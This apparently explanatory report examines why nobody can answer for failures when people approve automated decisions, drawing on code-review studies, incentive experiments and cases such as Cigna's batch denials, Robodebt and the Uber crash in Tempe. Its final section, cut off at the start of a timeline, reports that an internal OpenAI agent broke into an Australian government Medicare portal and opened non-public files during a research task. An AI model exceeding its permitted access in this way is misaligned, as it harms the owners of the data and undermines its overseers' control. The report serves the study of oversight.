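Overrides, which at Larkfield are rejections of changes that passed the tests, need the same breakdown by workload. If approvers override 6 per cent of changes on quiet days and 1 per cent on busy ones, they may be checking less when busy, unless the changes on those days happened to be easier. Assigning changes to days at random would rule that out.

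The remaining measurement is whether approvers lose anything by letting a queue build up, which would show in their pay, promotions, complaints from managers and transfers to other teams. Larkfield could also announce, on randomly chosen busy days, that nobody will count how many changes an approver finishes. If approvers then slow down and catch 15 of 20 planted errors while the queue grows, pressure was causing the hasty approvals. If they still approve after six minutes and catch five, habit or misplaced trust in the tests is a better explanation. Romanchuk and Bondar say that relying on test results is a necessity under overload and not a bias, so the second result would count against that claim, provided the approvers believed the announcement.

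### What would refute each explanation

Few of the authors claim that every accountability gap has the same cause, so a counterexample at Larkfield shows only that an explanation is wrong about Larkfield's gap. Testing a claim about most gaps requires results from many firms. Defenders of each explanation also have a way to explain away contrary results, which the investigator has to rule out before she sees the data.

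The component-fault explanation fails if Larkfield repairs every part that fell short of its standard, the panel confirms the repairs, and still nobody is accountable for the next failures. Its defenders can always blame another part afterwards, such as a test nobody had thought to write, so the investigator has to agree with them in advance on the standards that an approver's work, a test and a log must meet.

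The architectural explanation would be weaker if Larkfield appointed release owners with enough time, information and power, and the share of failures without an accountable owner didn't fall. It would also be weaker if firms with the same rules and the same ratio of volume to review capacity had very different shares. Romanchuk and Bondar's particular argument would be hard to defend if approvers facing five times their supposed capacity passed the questions on nearly every change they signed, without letting a queue build up. Nguyen and colleagues' claim that some configurations constitute the absence of accountability is harder to test. If we identify such a configuration only by noticing that nobody is accountable, the claim is true by definition. They would have to describe the configuration in other terms, and then a firm that had it and could still answer for its failures would refute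 the claim.

The argument from design goals implies that outsiders' approval matters. Larkfield probably has internal programs that no customer, auditor or regulator asks about. If approvers sign changes to those programs just as hastily, and nobody can answer for the failures, the wish to reassure outsiders doesn't explain much. The argument would also fail if Larkfield dropped its speed targets for a year and still had the same gap. A defender might reply that the managers secretly still wanted speed, but that would need its own evidence, such as a manager who praised the fastest approvers.

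To refute the incentive explanation, someone has to make the gap expensive for the people who could close it. Suppose the manager who sets the review time loses her bonus whenever nobody can explain a failure, she knows that a release owner would solve the problem, and she has the money to appoint one. If the post is still empty two years later, incentives aren't keeping the gap open. Raising Larkfield's liability would not be enough, because the loss might fall on another department. Defenders of the explanation must also say beforehand who gains from the gap and roughly how much, so that they can't explain away the result by finding some new benefit to the manager.

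## What studies of human review have measured

Few researchers have asked whether anyone could answer for a particular failure, but many more have measured how closely people read, what they miss, and how their behaviour changes with workload or pay. These measurements test claims that the four explanations depend on, such as the claim that reviewers with enough time understand what they approve.

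### Code review before AI agents

Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, interviewed and surveyed people at Microsoft and classified 570 review comments. Developers and managers mostly said the purpose of review was to find defects, but only about one comment in seven concerned a defect. Reviewers struggled most with understanding the change they were reviewing, a difficulty that long predates code written by AI agents.

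In *Modern Code Review* (2018), Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues examined about nine million reviewed changes at Google. The median developer reviewed about four changes a week and spent 2.6 hours on them, which suggests very roughly 40 minutes per change. The half hour that Larkfield's approvers need for each change is therefore plausible, but each approver faces 60 changes a day.

In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (2014), Shane McIntosh and colleagues studied how code review related to defects in three open-source projects. Coverage is the share of changes that anyone reviewed, and participation is how actively reviewers took part. They estimated that components with low coverage had up to two extra defects after release, and those with low participation had up to five. The poorly reviewed components may have had more defects for other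 reasons, but the result suggests that what reviewers do matters, as well as whether someone approved the change.

None of these teams was overloaded by agents, so the studies can't separate the four explanations. They do show that, even without that overload, an approval was weak evidence that the reviewer understood the work.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on rising volume comes from a study of one mid-sized software company, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). It followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes it part of the shared program. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests that each engineer merged per month.

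Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their early-2025 level. AI tools probably caused only part of this rise. He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that the tools multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026, but the size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI.

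| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| All pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Developers who reviewed (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests that merged | 91% | 85% |

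The total number of pull requests also tripled, so the percentages alone don't show how the work was divided. Of every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, about 11 had no human reviewer and 39 drew a written comment. For each of those 100, there were 310 in the later period, of which about 99 had no human reviewer and 65 drew a comment. The number with comments grew by two-thirds while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer commented on only slightly more than before. Similarly, the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled.

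This looks more like the fixed capacity for careful review that Romanchuk and Bondar would expect than the collapse they predict. Reviewers seem to have kept examining about as many changes as they could and approved more of the others without comment, though a silent approver may have understood the change and had nothing to add. The company also didn't require human approval for every change. Nearly a third went without human review, and towards the end the company began sending some through AI review and automatic approval.

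Pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size.

The company's measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. If the unread changes had been badly broken, engineers would have had to undo many more of them, so these figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

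Revert counts don't show that anyone understood the changes, since good tests and AI reviewers can keep faults out of code that nobody has read. A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault. Naito argues that institutions in general respond only to the errors they observe. Larkfield's staff would revert six of the 600 daily changes if 12 were faulty and they noticed half, or if 24 were faulty and they noticed a quarter. An error in overtime pay could easily go unnoticed for longer than two weeks.

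A single defective part is a poor explanation for why review declined across a whole company. The study can't separate the other three explanations, because the volume, the target and the tools all changed in the same period, and it has no data on what reviewers gained or lost by hurrying. The target was a design goal, but the announcement itself had little effect. Output rose as individual developers adopted the tools and used them more.

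A wider comparison suggests that some of the variation depends on who does the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap.

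Human review was much rarer for contributors classed as "fleet operators", presumably because they run many agents at once. It fell below 30 per cent of their pull requests, or to about 40 per cent in repositories that stayed active throughout. But their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so agents can't explain the part of the difference that existed then.

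### Missing a fault without being rushed

People can approve code they don't understand even when there is no backlog. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. The instructions said the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants moved on once the checks passed and they were satisfied with the code.

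In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero. Across all tasks, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the checking went wrong:

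- In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required checks.
- In 40, they examined a risk that was relevant to the task.
- In 35, they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect.
- In 30, they recognised the defect, and they fixed it in 26. They fixed two more by reading and editing the code directly or through a generic check.

Almost all the participants tested the code, so they would have passed a check based only on a log of whether they had done so. In five cases, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen.

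These results give some support to the component-fault explanation, with the reviewer as the faulty component. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although those groups had only six and seven people. Success rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen their first results. They didn't check more often in the second round, but they were better at interpreting what they found. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty.

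Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of this difference is probably time spent repairing the defects they found, so it does not by itself show that more time would have helped. The study also used small tasks with no real customers, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been high.

Besides reviewing the code that coding agents write, developers are asked to approve actions the agents take while working, such as running a command or reading a file. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about both. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 per cent did so, a difference small enough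 to be due to chance.

The same person may be careful with a block of code and casual with a request to run a command, so carelessness doesn't seem to be a fixed trait that Larkfield could remove by replacing the approver. One possible reason is the system's architecture, which presents code as a diff, a display of exactly which lines have changed, but may show little about what a command will do. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to carelessly approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands.

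The survey also contains some evidence about incentives. Half the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 46 per cent worried about being held responsible for such code. Those who felt more pressure to keep up with others were more likely to admit approving it, but the correlation was weak (0.21, where 1 is perfect). Only 20 per cent logged or audited what their agents did, so a court would have little to examine if the platforms' own records are as sparse as Farrag and Saber found.

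These results are all self-reported. Quickly approving a harmless action can also be sensible. Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers, mainly through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after screening out duplicates, rushed answers and suspected bots.

### Monitoring that nobody owns

In healthcare, difficulties with human review can begin before anyone is asked to approve anything. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025, BMC Health Services Research) interviewed people involved in developing and governing medical AI. They described a "responsibility vacuum" in which the work of monitoring a system after a hospital installs it is poorly defined, done inconsistently and undervalued.

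This account does not depend on a large volume of decisions. The gap is architectural if no job includes noticing that a model has become less accurate, and incentives keep it open if hospitals could create such a job but give more credit for launching new tools. The interviews support both readings, but they can't show how common the gap is or whether appointing someone would close it.

Even people explicitly assigned to monitor an AI system can doubt that their work matters. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between students and an AI assistant. The tutors had to comment on only five or more conversations a week, but they found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. The assistant was updated with the comments only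 once, because the lecturer wanted to assess their quality before letting them affect students.

Tutors found the job more interesting when a filter let them choose which conversations to read, but they were still unsure what effect their work had. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for a missing connection between a correction and the system it is meant to correct. The study didn't count missed errors, so we don't know whether bored tutors missed more of them. The study suggests that Larkfield should tell its approvers what happened to the changes they rejected.

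### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking or weighing other information. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because no alarm has sounded. In a related effect, complacency, people monitor a system less closely after it has worked well for a while.

Results from the Python study hint at complacency. Some tasks had an obvious defect that made the checks fail. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after such a task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is suggestive at best.

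*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) gives a clearer picture of deference, although it involved only five reviewers. They checked AI-generated video advertisements while viewing an AI judge's findings, and accepted 75 per cent of its flags about the product. Only 46 per cent of the judge's flags matched labels made by people who couldn't see its findings. On those figures, the reviewers accepted roughly 29 more flags in every hundred than unaided people would have supported. Some of the extra flags may have been real problems that unaided people missed.

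Other tools make review faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns cases in which a court may rule for a creditor because the debtor hasn't responded. Reviewers must check requirements such as the balance owed and the date of the last payment. They made 62 per cent fewer errors about the balance and 47 per cent fewer about the payment date and time limit when they used an assistant that cited the relevant documents. Reviews took 24 to 34 per cent less time, though the saving wasn't statistically significant for every requirement.

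The citations may be the key factor, because they direct the reviewer to the evidence instead of replacing it. Even with a similar saving, most of Larkfield's 600 daily changes would go unread.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024), an older survey that pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, shows why both results are possible. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. The systems tested are now old, and the experiments measured performance, not whether anyone could explain a decision. Larkfield would still be unwise to assume that adding a person to a process always improves it.

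### Experiments that change a suspected cause

In most studies so far, researchers have observed people at work or compared tools. A few experiments have varied reviewers' rewards or whether they expected to be questioned.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, changed the reward. They start from a reviewer who can accept the AI's answer or work out her own. Let *P*<sub>AI</sub> be the chance that the AI is right and *P*<sub>H</sub> the chance that she would be right. She gains *γ* for a correct decision, loses *β* for a wrong one, and spends effort worth *λ* if she does the work. If she looks only at her own gains, she does the work when

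(*P*<sub>H</sub> − *P*<sub>AI</sub>)(*γ* + *β*) > *λ*.

Suppose she would be right 90 per cent of the time if she did the work herself, and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. A correct decision earns her $100, a wrong one costs her $200, and the work costs her $60. Doing the work raises her expected result by only $30 (0.1 × the $300 difference between a right and a wrong decision), so she accepts the AI's answer even though she knows she would do better. If that difference were $1,000, she would do the work. This is the same reasoning as the break-even calculation for Larkfield's reviews, applied to one employee instead of the firm.

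In the experiment, 180 participants labelled distorted photographs while seeing an AI's suggestion and its level of confidence. They each had five minutes to label up to 30 images and could earn at most £1.80 from their answers. The experiment used three payment schemes.

| Payment scheme | Pay for a correct answer | Bonus for solving it oneself correctly | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where people usually beat the AI |
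|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6p | None | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 3p on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p when the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

The task, the AI and the time limit were the same for everyone, so the payment scheme caused the drop in reliance. This directly supports one link in the incentive argument, that people examine a machine's work less when examining it doesn't pay. Overall accuracy changed by only about one percentage point in either direction. The targeted bonus helped most where people could add something, but participants who received it also finished fewer images.

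The fixed bonus made review close to a formality. In 45 per cent of cases, participants chose to solve the image themselves and then gave the AI's answer, compared with 17 per cent under standard pay. Some must have agreed with the AI, but others said they had chosen this option to collect the bonus. If Larkfield paid its approvers for every change they opened in full, they would probably open many files but might not review them any more carefully.

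The stakes in this experiment were a few pence, participants didn't have to justify their answers, and Holstein and colleagues didn't vary the time limit. The nearest evidence on time comes from the research on patent examiners that Naito cites. Promoted examiners, who have less time for each application, grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid on average. This supports a premise of both the argument from volume and the argument from design goals, that less time leads to more lenient and less reliable approval. But promotion may also change other things, such as how closely a supervisor checks the examiner's work.

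In an older experiment, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants who were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias than those who weren't. This supports the objection that a signature can deter carelessness, but those participants, unlike Larkfield's approvers, had time to check.

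### Thresholds and extra tests

None of these studies raised a reviewer's workload step by step and recorded what she still understood, so the existence of Romanchuk and Bondar's threshold *τ* is untested. At the company with the doubling target, load per reviewer doubled and written comments became rarer, with no sudden break reported. But a company average can decline smoothly even if each reviewer gives up abruptly, as long as they do so in different months. Wu and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for future research, that developers look less closely at approval requests as the number in a session grows.

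We also don't know whether more automated tests lead people to inspect less. One participant in the Python study said of the tests and the required check, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Yet participants relied on the required check alone in only 6 of the 71 cases, and the study didn't vary the number of checks. At the company, AI review spread while human review shrank, so AI review may have replaced human review. But the number of pull requests also tripled, so reviewers may have read a smaller share because there was more to read.

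Larkfield could test these possibilities by keeping the volume constant and randomly assigning each change either 20 or 200 passing tests. If approvers opened the code half as often when they saw 200, Romanchuk and Bondar would be right that tests displace reading. The firm would then have to compare the faults that approvers no longer caught with those that the extra 180 tests caught.

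## Documented failures and which explanation fits each

Most of what we know about real accountability gaps comes from court papers, public inquiries and leaked documents. The best-known cases differ a lot in how much anyone has proved.

| Case | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna's PxDx system | Leaked documents, former employees, an early court ruling | Mostly allegations, which Cigna disputes |
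| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | A lawsuit and press reports of internal documents | Allegations |
| Medicare's WISeR pilot | Government records released after a lawsuit | Payment rules documented; effect on patients' health unmeasured |
| Australia's Robodebt | A royal commission that could compel witnesses | Findings |
| Uber crash in Tempe | A federal safety investigation and a guilty plea | Findings |
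| OpenAI and the Medicare portal in Australia | The company's admissions and officials' emails | Facts largely admitted; legality undecided in October 2026 |
| Breaches during AI developers' tests | Statements by the companies involved | Mostly the companies' own accounts |

### Cigna's batch denials

In many American states, a health insurer's doctor must review a claim before the company can refuse it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, were spending about a second on each review. Cigna's PxDx system checks each claim against a list of procedures the company accepts for each diagnosis. If the procedure isn't on the list for that diagnosis, the system marks the claim for denial, and a doctor signs the denials electronically in batches. Former employees said the doctors saw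 no patient records, and one said it took 10 seconds to sign 50 denials.

Internal documents showed that doctors issued over 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes each, the denials would have taken 50,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 140 doctors full time for those two months.

On this account, Cigna had a responsibility vacuum because the doctors had authority over the denials but lacked the information to understand them. But Cigna could have avoided this volume of work. It had previously paid many small claims without reading them, because a proper denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, told ProPublica that it had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars" and that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more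 doctors.

In a 2014 presentation, Cigna expected that adding a nerve test to the list would lead it to turn down 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a doctor's review had cost $200, reviewing all those claims would have cost nearly $3.6 million, more than Cigna expected to save. The saving therefore depended on denying claims cheaply. Cigna acknowledged in the presentation that patients would have a "negative customer experience" and might pay more themselves, and it added the test. In another document, it estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal.

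If ProPublica's account is right, incentives explain this case well, and the documents show that managers foresaw some of the harm to patients. The goal of showing human approval explains why a doctor signed at all, since the software could have issued the denials by itself. A component fault explains very little, because the list worked as its designers intended.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx existed to speed up payment of routine claims, and that nobody went without care, since the reviews came after treatment. A former executive who helped conceive the system said the legal department had approved it, so some of those involved may have thought it lawful.

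Patients could still hold Cigna accountable for individual decisions. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test. The Cigna doctor who signed his denial had turned down about 60,000 claims in one month. Van Terheyden appealed, lost, and went to an independent reviewer, who found seven months after the test that it had been justified. Cigna then paid, but no one was required to explain the system that had produced the bill. A committee of the House of Representatives later opened an investigation, as HealthLeaders reported, and other patients sued.

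The main ruling so far in that lawsuit is the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and considers whether they would amount to a breach of the law. Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because, according to Courthouse News, the plaintiffs hadn't identified the terms of their plans that entitled them to the money. He let some of them continue with claims about the use of PxDx. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' control over PxDx satisfied this. Drozd rejected a reading that lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *California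 Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). He was interpreting the plans, and hasn't found that Cigna's doctors only pushed buttons.

Three of the six plaintiffs lost their claims about PxDx for lack of records. Cigna's medical officer stated that patients always receive a particular letter after a PxDx denial and that these three had not received one. The plaintiffs believed that Cigna often concealed the system's role, but they had no evidence of this. People harmed by an automated decision may be unable to prove that it was automated unless the company's own files record it.

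In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) even denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In September 2025 the lawyers were still agreeing on how to search for documents (Danas, Tishyevich and colleagues, *Joint Stipulation*, 2025), and in January 2026 *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) listed the lawsuit.

### UnitedHealth's one per cent target

Gene Lokken, 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In their lawsuit, they blame nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with about six million others. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is only a guide and that doctors decide on coverage.

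The lawsuit is known for the claim that the tool has a 90 per cent error rate. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, this figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90 per cent. But with so few appeals, a company could wrongly refuse many people and rarely have to explain itself.

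According to a document described in the newsletter, naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool, set a target in 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day prediction, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the report is accurate, staff review could become a formality even when there was enough time for it, because the company could discipline them for reaching a different answer from the tool. Larkfield would create the same problem if it gave its approvers half an hour for each change but disciplined anyone who rejected one.

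The target supports the incentive explanation for employees' behaviour. It doesn't prove that UnitedHealth meant to deny necessary care, since managers may have trusted the predictions and wanted consistency. Documents from CVS, which owns another large insurer, refer more directly to money. According to a record of a March 2022 meeting, reported by the think tank CEPR, reducing prior authorisation (requiring approval before treatment) would make losses "too large to move forward".

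A federal judge dismissed most of the Lokken claims in February 2025 but let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith proceed. In January 2026 the plaintiffs were still asking the court to order UnitedHealth to hand over more material, and no court had ruled on how the company used the tool.

### California requires a clinician to decide

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting an AI tool deny care as not medically necessary. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must make that decision, and the tool must use information about the patient's own circumstances, not just group data.

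The law's effect is hard to judge, and there seems to be no published measurement of review times or denials before and after it. The Cigna plaintiffs were already relying on an older provision of California law, which required a competent licensed physician to make such denials. If a signature after 1.2 seconds satisfied the older rule, it might satisfy the new one, which sets no minimum time. If it didn't satisfy the older rule, California's problem was weak enforcement of a rule it already had. The new law also does little for patients like Lokken, whose plan was part of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare that federal law governs.

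### Paying vendors for savings

Medicare is the American public insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. In January 2026 the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), started a pilot called WISeR in six states. Doctors in the pilot need advance approval for 13 kinds of treatment or risk not being paid, and six technology companies use AI to assess the requests. According to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, CMS says that licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay.

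The vendors receive a share of what Medicare saves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, puts the share at up to 20 per cent, while HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* puts it at up to 25 per cent. The newsletter also quotes a warning by CMS's own actuary that the vendors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", so someone within CMS foresaw the problem.

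CMS did include some protection. Records obtained by EFF show that vendors aren't paid for denials reversed on appeal, and that slow or inaccurate decisions lower their quality scores. But a low score reduces payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. Unless CMS ends its contract, a vendor that loses 10 per cent still gains if careless denials raise its payments before the deduction by more than about 11 per cent.

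The early results are consistent with this incentive, but don't establish that it caused wrongful denials. Two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that researchers found use of the affected treatments fell by about 20 per cent compared with other states. The researchers couldn't tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or needed. Some were probably wasteful, since Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen by nearly 700 per cent in two years, as CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports. CMS could test the effect of the payments by giving some vendors a flat fee.

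Other failures in the pilot don't fit the incentive explanation. About a month before the launch, the vendor Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. A company trying only to maximise denials would not have done that. Another request in the pilot went unanswered for 83 days against a target of 72 hours, and it isn't obvious how a vendor would profit from that delay. The simplest explanation for these failures is that CMS insisted on launching six months after announcing the pilot.

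It is also unclear who decides. An anonymous engineer at one of the vendors told Think Global Health that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the AI does little. If he is right, patients who blame the software or the vendor are blaming the wrong party.

Patients have borne most of the consequences so far. Michael Edgerly, a veteran who could not walk because of back pain, waited three weeks for a vendor to refuse his injection and another four for approval. CMS asked at least four of the six vendors for explanations or corrective plans. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that CMS ordered Virtix to submit such a plan for missing deadlines, not for wrongly refusing treatment. Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* that in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which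 audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it. More than 60 members of Congress have asked CMS to end the pilot by 31 December 2026.

### Robodebt needed no AI

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a calculation that anyone could do by hand. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that average with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits. If the figures differed and the person couldn't disprove the difference, which often required payslips several years old, the department claimed a debt.

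Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and truthfully reports no income for the 13 fortnights she spends on benefits. Averaging spreads her $13,000 over the whole year, at $500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $6,500 of income while on benefits.

Staff had used averaging before, but usually after looking into the case. Automation removed most of that work, and the department went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week. It claimed at least A$1.76 billion in invalid debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million.

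A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in 2023. She found the scheme "neither legal nor fair", in the words of The Canberra Times' *New Services Australia boss to face big test at estimates*. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was not consistent with social security law. Early in 2015 officials told the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal that reached the cabinet a few weeks later no longer included this warning. Holmes found that Morrison allowed the cabinet to be misled by not asking why, a finding he rejects. She also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department, did nothing of substance when she learned of information showing that averaging was illegal.

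Officials later argued about whether they had received legal advice. When one witness was questioned about outside lawyers' doubts, Holmes replied, "If you've gotten advice, even if it's in draft form, it's legal advice," according to The Mandarin's *Like a child putting it hands over its eyes*.

Robodebt shows that accountability gaps don't require AI, or even technology that is hard to understand. Senior officials had authority over the scheme and could have understood it in ten minutes, so there was no responsibility vacuum at their level. Saving money is the design goal that best explains their conduct, since the government expected the scheme to save more than A$1 billion. Visible human approval of each debt wasn't a goal, because the scheme was meant to remove that work.

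Architecture helps explain why the scheme lasted so long. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled against averaging as early as 2017, but their decisions were unpublished and bound only the parties. The department didn't appeal to a level where a ruling would have attracted attention, and it kept using averaging on everyone else. Holmes also found that officials misled the ombudsman who investigated in 2017. The department therefore kept outsiders with the power to judge the scheme from affecting it, which is how Davies describes an accountability sink.

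In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone couldn't justify a debt. It then cancelled or repaid the debts, paid A$112 million in a settlement and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million, all at taxpayers' expense. Individuals faced lighter consequences. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times, but those who had left couldn't be demoted or fined. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it, and reversed that decision only in 2025.

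### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the car's only occupant, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she had been looking at her phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that the car had detected the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber's engineers had made the system delay its emergency response by one second. They had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

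Uber had also cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one about five months earlier. Supervisors could check recordings of the operators but rarely did, and the division had no dedicated safety manager. The NTSB concluded that Uber's inadequate safety culture led to its poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to guard against complacency. It also criticised Arizona for not overseeing the tests enough.

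In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and no manager faced charges. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family.

Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She had a brake pedal, and the NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Naumov's formal test correctly classifies her as responsible, but it omits the people who decided to put one operator alone in a car that rarely needed intervention.

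The argument from volume doesn't apply, because Vasquez had only one car to supervise and no queue of decisions to approve. Uber did give her other tasks, such as monitoring diagnostic messages on a screen and tagging events for later review, but the NTSB found that her phone had distracted her. The record supports a component fault within a bad architecture. Replacing Vasquez probably wouldn't have been enough, because the NTSB's findings on complacency suggest that other operators would eventually have looked away too. Uber seems to have drawn the same conclusion, because it went back to two operators and left Volvo's braking on. There is less evidence that incentives caused the failure. A second operator costs money, but the NTSB didn't establish that Uber had knowingly accepted more risk to save a salary.

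### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent broke into a Services Australia portal and opened non-public files. Services Australia was formerly the Department of Human Services, and the portal is for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patients' records.

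Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released on 23 November.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
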